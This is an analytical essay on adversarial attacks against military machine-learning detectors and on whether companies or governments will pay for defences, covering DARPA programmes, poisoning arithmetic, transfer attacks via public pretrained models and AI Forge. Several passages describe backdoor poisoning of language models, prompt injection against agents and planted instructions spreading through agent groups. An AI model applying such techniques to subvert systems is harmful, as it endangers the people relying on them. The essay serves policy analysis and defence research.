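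| Task | Required score | Labels to train, then to adapt (phase 1) | Labels to train, then to adapt (phase 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | 80% | 100,000, then 1,000 | 100, then 100 |
| Classifying images | 97% | 1,000,000, then 1,000 | 1,000, then 100 |

These targets were less extreme than the slogan of a million-fold reduction. The classification test used ImageNet, a public collection with about 1.3 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories, so the final target of 1,000 labels was about a 1,300-fold reduction. A model would still have had to learn each category from an average of one labelled picture. A million-fold reduction would have left about one picture for all 1,000 categories. DARPA apparently reached its million-fold figure by assuming that good models typically need one to ten billion labelled examples, far more than ImageNet contains.

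The programme's total cost does not appear to be public. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows $6.25 million for fiscal 2019 and a request for $14.5 million for 2020. The figures for GARD, the programme on defences against deception, were similar, at $6.1 million and $17.2 million. A team at the University of British Columbia received $1.3 million over three years as a subcontractor, according to UBC (2019).

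Most of the published results come from participants. Burghouts (2021), whose team worked on detecting an object from a single label, wrote that DARPA had selected the team for the second phase because of its performance in the first. PLAI, the British Columbia team's research group, reports on its page *Few-Shot Learning* that the team's few-shot classifier beat the best earlier results on a standard benchmark by up to 6.1 percent.

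IBM's account is the most detailed. Its contract ran from August 2019 to May 2023, well beyond the planned 36 months, and included a third phase. The company says it often had the best results of any team and clearly beat the baseline from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Aerial images were difficult for its second-phase detector. Training on images rotated in steps of 90 degrees helped, but in some tests the older detector still did better.

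IBM's report does not claim a million-fold reduction in its summary or conclusions. DOT&E's *LwLL* (2023), from the Pentagon's test office, still gave that as the goal in March 2023. DARPA's page now marks the programme as complete and lists no scores. The programme probably improved learning from few labels, but there is no public evidence that it came close to its million-fold target.

### How scarcity helps an attacker

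Fifty poisoned images make up 0.005 percent of a training set of a million, but 2.5 percent of a set of 2,000. How much this difference matters depends on the attack. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share when they planted backdoors in language models. If detectors behave the same way, 50 images with a rare trigger might be enough in either set. The share should matter more when an attacker wants a model to confuse two types of vehicle without any trigger, because clean images of those vehicles then counteract the poisoned ones.

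Few-shot learning is the extreme case. If a developer represents a new vehicle by the average of the features of five pictures, an attacker who replaces one picture moves that average by a fifth of the distance between the old picture's features and the new one's. With 500 pictures, the same replacement moves it by only a five-hundredth of that distance. Each labeller also has more influence when there are few of them. If four cleared experts split the labelling equally, one who has taken a bribe controls a quarter of the labels.

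The defender's one advantage with a small training set is that people can check all of it. At ten seconds per image, inspecting 2,000 images takes less than six hours, while a million takes about 2,800 hours. Inspectors find wrong labels, but they can miss poisoned images that are correctly labelled. Checking everything also becomes impractical if developers make up for the lack of labels with large amounts of unlabelled footage, some of which the enemy may have staged.

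### The number of examples a robust model needs

Scarcity also makes it harder to defend a model against evasion. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an image has 10,000 inputs. Each averages 1 when a vehicle is present and −1 when there is none, and varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 10. The developer averages the labelled examples, after reversing the sign of those without a vehicle, and uses the result as the weights $w_i$ of a linear model. An attacker may shift each input by $\varepsilon=0.5$, which is half the size of the clue. When a vehicle is present, the average score under attack is

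$$\sum_i w_i-\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

With one example, the weights are mostly noise. They still add up to about 10,000 because the positive and negative errors largely cancel, but the attacker can exploit errors of either sign and remove about 40,000. With 100 examples, the errors are much smaller and the attacker can remove only about 5,800.

| Labelled examples | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
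|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 30 | About 100% | 79% |
| 100 | About 100% | 99.8% |

A developer who tested only for ordinary accuracy would stop collecting at about ten examples, when the model is still nearly defenceless.

A better algorithm would not remove this gap. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved for a model of this kind that robust learning can need on the order of $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of inputs. If that factor applied exactly to a detector that needs 2,000 labelled colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a robust version would need about 776,000.

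The figure is only an illustration, because neighbouring pixels in real images are closely related and this simple model ignores that. But Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on popular image datasets. The model that led RobustBench in 2023 trained on 50 million synthetic images for a task with only 50,000 labelled training images, which also suggests that robustness requires more data.

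People don't need to label all the extra examples. In the calculation above, a model trained on one example is right 84 percent of the time, so it can label further images itself. Its mistakes weaken the average clue from 1 to 0.68, so about 220 images labelled this way are roughly as useful as 100 correctly labelled ones. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved that this approach closes the gap in Schmidt and colleagues' model. It also used 500,000 unlabelled images to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 5 points.

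This is encouraging for a force with archives full of drone video, at least for common targets. It helps much less with a vehicle that rarely appears in the archives.

### The risk in borrowed models

Public pretrained models reduce the need for labels, but they may contain backdoors that survive fine-tuning. A force that turned to a public model because it had little data will also have few examples to use in looking for backdoors.

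Borrowing a public model also helps an enemy who hasn't tampered with anything. If the developers of a ResNet-50 classifier keep the borrowed layers fixed and train only a new last layer for ten vehicles, anyone who downloads the public model has about 99.9 percent of the classifier's parameters. The enemy can then design a pattern that makes a tank's features resemble those of a civilian truck, without seeing the last layer. Fine-tuning the earlier layers makes the enemy's copy less exact but may not make it useless.

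An armed force could instead pretrain its own model on its own unlabelled footage. It would then no longer depend on a downloaded model, but it would need more computing and would lose everything the public model had learned from other people's pictures. Protecting the footage from tampering would also become more important.

### What companies have and have not solved

The claim that companies neglect learning from few examples is hard to defend in general. Labels cost companies money too, and hospitals and farms are also short of them. IBM's system for DARPA drew on publicly available work that other companies had already done. Two of the four networks in its final image classifier used a Google design and one used a Microsoft design. DINO and the translation model came from Facebook, now Meta. Companies also sell tools that reduce labelling. *TAGLETS* discloses that one of its researchers,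 Stephen Bach, advises one such company, Snorkel AI.

Martinez and colleagues cite an estimate that annual investment in AI research and development is about $30 billion. DARPA requested about 0.05 percent of that amount for Learning with Less Labels in 2020, though the $30 billion covered every kind of AI research. The MIT study advised the Pentagon to use commercial technology where it could and to choose its own investments carefully. By 2023, Arbelle and colleagues expected most future solutions to build on foundation models, the large general models that companies train on huge collections of text and images.

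They also found that foundation models did poorly on expert tasks, such as matching technical drawings in car manuals with the text that described them. The result dates from 2022, and models have improved a great deal since. Car makers have reasons to pay for a solution, so commerce might well close this gap by itself.

Few commercial customers need a model that recognises foreign air-defence vehicles in thermal video or radar images, and a company that wanted to build one would have trouble getting the images. Advances in general models may still carry over to military tasks, as they did to aerial images in IBM's work, but someone has to adapt the models and test how well they work.

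Testing a detector requires labelled images beyond those used for training, even if training needed only a few. If a detector finds the vehicle in all 20 available test images, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 independent images without a miss. Simulated images can't replace these, because the test is meant to establish whether the detector works on the real vehicle.

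## Why companies may spend too little on these defences

Few civilian customers need a detector for foreign air-defence vehicles, so companies have little reason to harden one against attack. That alone doesn't mean they spend too little. In the economic sense, companies underinvest when they don't do work that would benefit society by more than it costs. Low spending can be a sensible response to a rare threat, or to defences that don't work. Anyone who claims that companies underinvest has to explain why a company would gain less from a defence than society does.

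### Research whose gains others capture

Suppose a company could spend $5 million to find a better way of training detectors to resist patches, and the method would save each of ten companies $1 million. The research is worth $10 million, but the company that funds it saves only $1 million, so it will go ahead only if it can charge the other nine. Charging for a training method is hard because competitors can use it for free once it appears in a paper or a departing employee reveals it. Published research is a public good because many can use it at once and it is hard to exclude those who haven't paid.

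The economist Richard Nelson made this argument in 1959, in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research". A company that can capture the full value of an invention has reason to do the right amount of research. Companies are least likely to capture the full value of basic research, because nobody can predict which products will come of it or who will sell them.

Kenneth Arrow extended the argument in 1962. In a summary that Quotewise reproduces, he expected a free market to underinvest in research because it is risky, because inventors can keep only part of the gains, and because of increasing returns in use, meaning that an idea costs the same to discover whether one company uses it or a thousand do. He also pointed out that restricting an idea to profit from it leaves it underused. For example, a company that patents its training method earns more from it, but fewer detectors use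 the method than could do so at no extra cost.

Applied research spills over too, because rivals can free-ride on improvements to products and processes, as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) notes. But the shortfall in spending should be larger for a general theory of which models can be defended, like the one DARPA's GARD programme sought, than for a filter that a company builds into its own product and sells.

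A company that catches someone fooling its model could warn others, but the warning would benefit them and embarrass the company. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reported on a workshop of researchers, lawyers, officials and company staff. It found few trusted channels for such warnings and suggested that companies might lack the incentive even to identify attacks.

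Companies give some research away. IBM released its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in 2018, before it received DARPA funding, and Google employees wrote some of the first papers on adversarial examples. Publishing attracts good staff and can bring in customers for other products, so spillovers weaken the incentive to do research but do not remove it. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to subsidies but finds that the evidence still favours a general presumption of underinvestment. That presumption covers scientific and technological knowledge as a whole, and gives little indication of how large the underinvestment is in any one field.

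### Harm that falls on third parties

If an enemy fools a drone's detector, soldiers may die, while the supplier might lose only a contract. This kind of harm is an externality, which the decision-maker doesn't take into account because it falls on others.

A model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002 shows how much difference it can make. Without any defence, an attack succeeds with probability $v$ and causes a loss $L$. Spending $z$ on defence lowers the probability to $v/(\alpha z+1)$, where $\alpha$ measures how much protection each dollar buys. (This is a simple version of one of the formulas they considered.) The total expected cost is

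$$z+\frac{vL}{\alpha z+1}$$

The first dollars prevent the most harm, and each further dollar prevents less. The company should stop when one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

$$\frac{\alpha vL}{(\alpha z+1)^2}=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad z=\frac{\sqrt{v\alpha L}-1}{\alpha}$$

As an invented example, suppose $v$ is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.00001 per dollar, and a successful attack would cost the company $10 million and society $250 million, including the company's loss.

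| | Counting only the company's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a successful attack | $10 million | $250 million |
| Best spending | $0.35 million | $2.1 million |
| Remaining chance of success | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Remaining expected loss to society | $11.2 million | $2.2 million |

Spending another $1.8 million would reduce expected harm by $8.9 million. The company declines because its own expected loss would fall by only $0.36 million.

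The table also shows why low spending is weak evidence of negligence. Without a defence, society's expected loss is $50 million, but the best amount to spend is only $2.1 million because further spending achieves so little. A company that would lose less than $500,000 in a successful attack should spend nothing.

Spending also depends on how well the available defences work. If each dollar bought a hundredth as much protection, the company facing a $10 million loss would also spend nothing, while the best amount for society to spend would rise to about $12 million. Many published defences against deceptive inputs have failed against attackers who prepared for them, so companies may spend little on robustness partly because the products are poor.

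Better products depend on research, whose value can be estimated with the model. Suppose research made each dollar of defence ten times as effective, raising $\alpha$ from 0.000001 to 0.00001. The company's total expected cost, including defence spending, would fall from $1.83 million to $0.79 million. The company would therefore pay at most about $1 million for the research, although 100 similar companies would together save $103 million.

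Gordon and Loeb derived the model "without using any data", according to *Gordon-Loeb Models*, a set of lecture slides from Colorado State University. But their own institution, the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2007), reports that tests in several settings have at least partly confirmed it.

The Gordon-Loeb model leaves out much that matters for machine learning. It treats the chance of attack as fixed in advance, but a real enemy looks for a way around each defence. It also assumes that returns diminish smoothly, though a filter may be almost worthless until it covers every kind of patch. The original model covers only one period. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* extends it over time, allows defences to wear out, and finds a higher efficient level of spending. However, a defence that attackers learn to evade within months would wear out unusually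 fast, which would lower the efficient level again.

With the formula above, the best amount to spend always rises with $v$. Under other assumptions that Gordon and Loeb examined, it can drop when systems are most vulnerable, because they cost too much to protect. A company whose detector anyone can fool might then sensibly add a second sensor instead of hardening the detector.

Courts could close the gap between private and social losses by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Musser and colleagues found that US law rarely did this in 2023. Negligence, product liability and contract law all apply to AI products in principle, but courts almost never ruled on liability for a security failure because companies disclaimed warranties and the law limited who could sue and for what. Military suppliers have further protection because the US Supreme Court, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*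 (1988), shielded contractors from many claims over designs that the government had approved.

### Buyers who cannot see what they are buying

Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued in a 2006 article in *Science* that software customers often don't reward companies for security, because they can't tell secure products from insecure ones. Without that reward, a company may have less reason to pay for security.

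Suppose a robust detector costs $1.2 million to supply and is worth $1.3 million to the buyer, while a fragile one costs $0.8 million and is worth $0.9 million. A buyer who can't tell them apart and thinks each equally likely will offer at most $1.1 million. At that price, suppliers of robust detectors lose money and withdraw. Buyers work out that only fragile detectors are left and offer $0.9 million. Nobody sells a robust detector, although a sale at $1.25 million would have benefited both sides.

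This problem is worse for machine learning than for most software. Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which is the quality a buyer can easily measure. A supplier that hardens its detector may therefore look worse in a competition decided by standard test scores. Repairing a model after delivery usually lowers accuracy too, so companies may leave models with known weaknesses in service, as Musser and colleagues note.

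Buyers also have no accepted standard to ask for. Someone buying encryption can demand a well-known algorithm that experts have tried to break for years. In *AI Security*, an excerpt from their 2023 book, Siva Kumar and Anderson cite the view of computer security professor David Evans that an attack on an operating system's protections should have less than a one in 400 million chance of succeeding. They write that attacks on the most robust machine learning models succeed about half the time. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but a supplier of machine learning could not honestly promise a buyer odds anywhere near one in 400 million.

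Some customers don't know that they need to ask about these defences. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that many security analysts expected the algorithms in popular free toolkits to be secure already, because large companies had released them. One customer of a cloud service assumed that the provider supplied robust algorithms. But Musser and colleagues report that most machine learning libraries resize and prepare images with functions that an attacker can exploit, although safer alternatives are available. The libraries' defaults often favour speed and small gains in performance.

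### A small military market with secret requirements

A carmaker that spends $20 million protecting its cameras can spread the cost over a million cars, at $20 each. A company that spent the same amount but sold only 500 drones would have to add $40,000 to the price of each one.

Secrecy reduces the return further. The supplier may need to hire people with security clearances and may not learn which tricks the armed force has already seen. It can't advertise the result to other customers or publish it to impress potential recruits, so classified work offers few of the rewards that help explain IBM's free toolbox. Often the supplier also has only one possible buyer, who can press for a lower price once the supplier has spent its money. A company that foresees this will wait for a contract before it starts.

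In interviews, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which attack would harm it most, and the answers suggest how far commercial worries differ from military ones. Ten chose data poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, such as printed patches, and the researchers suggest this was because none of the organisations had cars or drones. DARPA also justifies some of its research by the lack of a commercial payoff.

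A small market can still work, though. Armed forces get many things that civilians don't want, such as tank armour, by paying a supplier to develop them. If a robust detector is worth its full cost, the Pentagon can order one and test it before accepting it. Whether it gets a good one depends partly on whether it knows what to ask for. In November 2022 its digital and AI office invited companies to offer testing tools, including ones that measure adversarial robustness, according to Siva Kumar and Anderson. They also quote the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. The commission called the protection of AI systems "an afterthought" and the investment in research inadequate. That criticism applied to government buyers as well as their suppliers.

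### Competition that rewards speed

Suppose two suppliers are racing to win a contract for a detector, and three months of adversarial testing would make either supplier's product safer. If both test, each has an even chance of winning. If only one tests, the other delivers first and probably wins. Each therefore has a reason to skip the tests whatever its rival does. If both skip them, their chances are even again, but the buyer gets an untested detector.

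The race to deliver leads suppliers to skip tests only if the buyer values early delivery and can't see that tests are missing. Where buyers ask about security, suppliers can compete on it instead. Anthropic has published figures, some of them unflattering, on how often prompt injection succeeds against its models, which suggests that some customers ask.

There is some evidence that organisations develop and adopt AI in haste. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) judges that companies often adopt new AI features faster than they can secure them. Siva Kumar and Anderson cite a study of AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19, which found that developers had often relaxed their standards to build models quickly. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier interviews with 72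 participants, in which machine learning practitioners gave priority to making a product work and treated security as a side issue.

Delaying a useful diagnostic tool in a pandemic or a drone in a war can also do harm, so not every skipped test is a mistake. But security is harder to add later to a machine learning system than to most software. If developers switch to a safer function for preparing images, they often have to retrain the model, because it learned from images prepared by the old one.

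### What surveys of industry show

The best-known early evidence is a study by Siva Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft. They interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. Only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it.

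This fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that organisations faced more pressing threats. One analyst told the researchers that his organisation's main threats were malware and deceptive emails aimed at its staff, and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". If he was right about the threats, his organisation was spending its money sensibly. The sample contained no start-ups and drew heavily on security-conscious fields such as health care and banking, so organisations in general may have been doing even less to protect their machine learning.

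More organisations now assess the security of AI tools before deploying them. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, 64 percent had a process for doing so, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Forty percent checked periodically, 24 percent checked only once, and about a third had no process. A process could range from a supplier questionnaire to a full red-team attack, so these percentages don't show how many organisations test for adversarial weaknesses.

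British companies appear to do much less. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 31 percent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it between August and December 2025. Of these, 24 percent had practices to manage the security risks. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because the British one represents businesses of every size, most of them small, and its 24 percent is a share of a group that includes companies only considering AI.

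The British figures are also relevant to whether buyers can judge security. Only 15 percent of businesses reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers, though the share was 48 percent among large businesses.

Small losses may explain the low spending. The same survey found that phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages, was by far the most common attack and affected 38 percent of businesses. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and the threshold for the costliest 5 percent of cases was only £4,000. In the Gordon-Loeb example, companies with losses that small should spend nothing. But DSIT asked businesses what a breach had cost them, whereas the theory concerns the cost to everyone else. The survey also missed attacks that nobody noticed, and a successful attack on a model could easily go undetected.

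In the most recent academic survey, Kakkad and colleagues questioned 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. If this pattern held more widely, the people who build models would be among those less likely to ask for defences, but 12 people are too few to establish that.

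None of these surveys measures spending. One available measure of effort is the share of academic AI research devoted to adversarial machine learning, which Musser and colleagues put at less than 1 percent "by some counts". The figure shows that the field was small in 2023, but universities and their funders determine that share, so it is weak evidence about companies. No one knows what the right share would be. Musser and colleagues wrote only that industry "may underinvest" in security. Several of them worked on AI security and would have had a professional interest in more funding.

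### Where companies do spend

Private money has nevertheless gone into AI security. When *AI Security* appeared, Anderson worked at Robust Intelligence, a start-up that tested and protected models. Cisco, a maker of network equipment, agreed to buy it in 2024. In 2025, two large security companies also bought start-ups. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point bought Lakera, whose products guard language models against prompt injection. Established companies don't buy start-ups in a field unless they expect customers to pay. The purchases are a poor measure of research, though, since a buyer may mainly want a sales team or a product.

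The laboratories that build language models also have a strong reason to work on prompt injection, because a customer won't give an agent access to email if any message can take it over. Google researchers did most of the work on CaMeL, the design that separates trusted from untrusted text. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with each other, worked on the study that broke most of 12 published defences. They published the results for anyone to use, which is more than the theory of spillovers would predict.

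That study also shows that spending on defences doesn't guarantee protection. A customer comparing them beforehand could not easily have told that they would fail.

Other industries have their own reasons to invest in defences. Banks lose money when a forged cheque fools their software, and email providers have fought spammers for decades. Hospitals and banks must protect personal records, which a model can leak. Carmakers face the problem most similar to the military's. Lohn recounts that in 2019 the Chinese company Tencent demonstrated three attacks on Tesla cars, one of which fooled a machine learning component and made a car veer. A defence that helps a car read a defaced road sign might also help an autonomous military vehicle on a road.

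Carmakers have more reason to prepare for distribution shift than for a determined attacker, because rain, glare and snow are common and few people want to cause crashes. Their cameras also point along the road at fairly short range, whereas surveillance drones look down from a distance, often with thermal cameras.

Companies therefore supply some defences much more than others. The judgements in the last column are approximate because nobody publishes spending by type of defence.

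| Defence | Who loses without it | Private supply |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a valuable model from theft | Mainly its owner | Strong incentive |
| Resisting spam, fraud and altered malware | The company and its customers, often daily | Long established |
| Limiting prompt injection in commercial agents | Customers, who may stop buying | Growing quickly, with uncertain results |
| Coping with bad weather and poor light | Drivers and carmakers | Substantial |
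| Finding backdoors in a downloaded model | The user, who paid the publisher nothing | Some scanning products; much of the research on hidden triggers is public |
| Protecting overhead, thermal or radar detectors from patches and decoys | Armed forces | Little public sign of it without a government contract |
| Proofs and general theory of robustness | Everyone who uses models | Some published company research, but hard to sell |

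Learning from few examples belongs near the top of such a table, because companies also want to save on labels.

Private supply may grow in the lower rows too, as it did for ordinary software. In July 2001 a worm named Code Red exploited one faulty line in a Microsoft program. In January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security flaws, and it then changed how its programmers worked. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that reported vulnerabilities fell by 45 percent between two versions of Windows and by 91 percent between two versions of Microsoft's database software. At least 122 organisations had adopted some form of the new method by 2020. This account of Microsoft's success comes from its own employees, but the company clearly did respond once attacks became public and expensive.

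Military suppliers may not get such a warning. Someone who writes a worm soon reveals it by using it, but an enemy who finds a pattern that hides tanks has good reason to save it for a war.

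## The government argument for paying, and the objections to it

A military supplier that gets no warning of an attack has little reason to prepare for one. US officials have used gaps like this to argue that the government should pay for research on defences. Their argument has four premises:

1. Enemies can exploit the weaknesses of military machine learning, with serious effects.
2. Companies leave important work on defences undone.
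3. More research would lead to better defences.
4. Paying for research is a better remedy than the alternatives, such as stricter rules for suppliers.

Officials usually state the first two premises and say little about the others. But someone can accept the first three and still think a purchasing rule would do more good per dollar than a grant.

### From the commission to the Action Plan

Public funding for this research came before most of the official arguments for it. By February 2019 DARPA and IARPA had announced their main programmes, GARD and TrojAI, while the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was just starting work. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress created the commission through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 and told it to examine, among other things, how to foster investment in basic and advanced research.

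Jason Matheny, a former head of IARPA who served on the commission, argued early for the second premise. *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) reports his estimate that less than 1 percent of the money going into AI addressed its vulnerabilities. A small share doesn't prove neglect, though, since most homeowners spend less than 1 percent of the price of their house on locks, and many of those locks are good enough.

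NSCAI finished its work in March 2021. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of its final report, lists attacks on AI among five threats to the United States. The commission wrote that such attacks were already affecting commercial systems. It argued that investment in research was inadequate, citing a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their models. The survey appears to be the Microsoft study by Siva Kumar and colleagues, in which case the correct figure is three of the 25 organisations that gave usable answers. It measured how well equipped organisations felt, which is only indirect evidence of what they spent.

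The remedies in that chapter are also narrower than the diagnosis. For attacks on AI, the commission proposed a national framework for assessing threats and dedicated red teams. It didn't ask for research grants for this, although it did ask for more DARPA funding to counter AI-generated propaganda. Its main call for money was for AI in general. It wanted the country to invest "substantially more" in AI innovation, according to NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, and proposed doubling non-defence AI research funding every year to reach $32 billion in 2026.

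Congress included more than 19 of the commission's recommendations in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, according to Siva Kumar and Anderson. The act became law in January 2021, two months before the commission's final report, so it must have drawn on earlier publications by the commission.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asked DARPA to lead a research programme on adversarial robustness, interpretability (understanding how models reach their outputs) and control. The commission had mainly wanted to protect systems that the government was going to use anyway, but the plan also treated robustness as a way for the government to use more AI. It said that even developers don't fully understand how their most advanced models work, and that this makes the models hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake.

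### AI Forge

That request led to AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of US university research, announced on 1 June 2026. Their partner is the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026 the administration was reportedly planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

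Military systems may have to work in life-or-death situations, act faster than people can supervise and meet strict certification standards. In its list of research challenges, DARPA argues that companies underfund problems like these because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". The programme's manager was blunter in a talk that August, where one of his slides read "The market will not solve this organically" (Marge, 2026, *Frontier AI for National Security*). Neither he nor DARPA supports the claim with a figure for what companies spend.

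The list came from a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. DARPA describes the outcome as a consensus. Knowing that buyers and suppliers agree on what is hard is useful, but the companies had something to gain. According to Marge's diagram of the programme, the companies are to supply model credits, computing and advice on which projects to choose. In return they can expect intellectual property, early software, security clearances for facilities and access to promising researchers.

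DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher", lasting up to a year, with several awards each year. Only US universities and military academies can lead them. Riverside Research, a nonprofit organisation, collects the proposals, and a council that includes DARPA and NSF chooses the winners after a day of pitches. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, says in *About AI Forge* that the first round capped budgets at $1.5 million, not counting computing.

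Six awards a year at that cap would cost $9 million, slightly less than the Pentagon requested for GARD alone in fiscal 2024, and AI Forge also has to cover interpretability and control. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts the agency's investment in AI since 2018 at more than $2 billion, so AI Forge is small by comparison.

The first round had five challenges on adversarial robustness:

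- **Compromised training data.** DARPA considers it probably impossible to check everything in an internet-sized dataset, and wants models that stay safe even if some of the data is bad. One known technique splits the data among many models, which then vote. If 1,001 models each learn from a separate share, 250 poisoned documents can corrupt at most 250 of them, so an answer that leads the runner-up by more than 500 votes is safe. But each model would know very little, and every answer would require running all of them.
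- **Attackers that adapt.** An enemy's AI could probe a system thousands of times a second. DARPA wants defences that recognise probing, respond to it and make the attack more expensive.
- **Groups of agents.** The group should keep working when an enemy has taken over some of its members. A classic result from 1982 shows that a group exchanging unsigned messages can't be sure of reaching agreement if a third or more of its members are traitors. Agents built on the same model might all obey the same planted instruction, and one document could then push the group past that limit.
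- **Models that keep learning.** A model that learns continuously from new data has to tell a real change in conditions from a slow poisoning attack. DARPA also wants ways to remove a bad lesson without retraining the whole model.
- **Credible tests.** DARPA wants standard measures of performance under adaptive attack that certification officials can rely on.

Several of these problems also worry companies that sell language models and agents. The claim that private spending leaves a gap is most plausible for overhead, thermal and radar detectors, but none of the five challenges mentions those sensors, printed patches or decoys. The work on continual learning could help a drone's detector, but the programme mostly concentrates on the kind of model for which DARPA's economic argument is weakest.

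The one-year limit also fits the argument poorly. Companies are least likely to pay for general theory, which often takes longer than a year. Marge's reason for the short projects is that government procurement takes years while AI companies release new models every few months. That is a good reason to keep projects short when they test ideas, but less so when they look for a proof.

Nearly 130 universities responded to the request for information, which DARPA says "validates" an urgent nationwide demand for the programme. The response shows that universities want research money, but they would probably have responded to a well-funded programme on almost any AI topic.

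No award appears to be public. The first round had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, when the programme's website still listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. DARPA had promised to revise the challenges every six months, and a second list has since appeared in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. It has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a new area, AI assurance. Adversarial robustness went from five challenges to two. One covers completing a mission against an enemy who adapts, and the other covers keeping AI secure and available through an attack. Both are broad enough to include most of the original five, so the shorter list may not mean less work on robustness.

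### What other governments pay for

Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with £8.22 million of initial government funding, which was about $10 million, or roughly one year of funding for GARD. The laboratory brings together intelligence and defence agencies, the AI Security Institute and universities such as Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The government called its contribution "catalytic" and invited companies to add their own money. How much they add would be some evidence on the second premise. If companies contribute readily, they value the work but may have needed someone to organise it.

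The European Union has much more money for defence research in general. The European Defence Fund has a little under €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, about a third of it for research and the rest for developing equipment. It can pay the full cost of a research project, which normally has to include organisations from at least three countries. One of its first calls was for work on "frugal learning", or methods that need little data. The fund also supported FaRADAI, a project that aims to produce models that are both frugal and robust. The fund's total covers everything from ships to ammunition, so it is a poor guide to spending on adversarial defences. The fund also has a different purpose, which is mainly to make Europe's defence industry more competitive and less fragmented. The European Defence Agency, which mostly coordinates its members' work, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in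 defence in 2025.

Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to have a reliable figure for China's spending on robustness. Its published defence budget doesn't separate AI from other research. In 2019 researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated, with low to moderate confidence, that all Chinese public spending on AI research came to a few billion dollars in 2018. That estimate includes civilian work and doesn't show how much went to attacks or defences. An American official who argues for more money because China is spending more on robustness is therefore guessing.

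### Would companies do it anyway?

Marge's slides mention $3 trillion "already spent" that the programme could build on, presumably private-sector spending on AI. Companies with budgets on that scale could easily pay for a $1.5 million university project. If they haven't, it may be because they don't value the research, as DARPA believes. They may also be doing similar work without publishing it.

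Google's work on CaMeL and Anthropic's part in the study of poisoned documents are some evidence for the objection. But the UK government's AI Security Institute also worked on that study, so it is hard to say who would have done it alone.

Public money could also replace private money. The best evidence comes from defence research as a whole. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen studied several decades of data from rich countries and found that when government-financed research in an industry rises by 10 percent, privately financed research rises by roughly 5 percent. This suggests that defence funding increases private research spending on average, but the average may not hold for AI, where companies already compete fiercely for a limited number of researchers. If a grant mostly raises salaries or moves a professor from one robustness project to another, the amount of research grows by less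 than the spending.

The objection is therefore strong for prompt injection, poisoned language models and learning from few labels, but weak for field trials against military vehicles, which companies can't run without the armed forces' permission.

### Rules instead of grants

The Pentagon could require suppliers to protect their models as a condition of sale. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* proposes doing this through compliance programmes modelled on the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. An organisation would have to consider the risk of attack before deploying a model, change its computer systems to make attacks harder, and write a plan for responding to one. The programmes would be mandatory for government systems, companies selling to the government and high-risk private uses, and optional elsewhere.

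Most of these steps need no new research, so they could start soon. They would also help buyers tell a robust detector from a fragile one, provided that someone checks the work, because a supplier can fill in a form about patches without making its detector any harder to fool.

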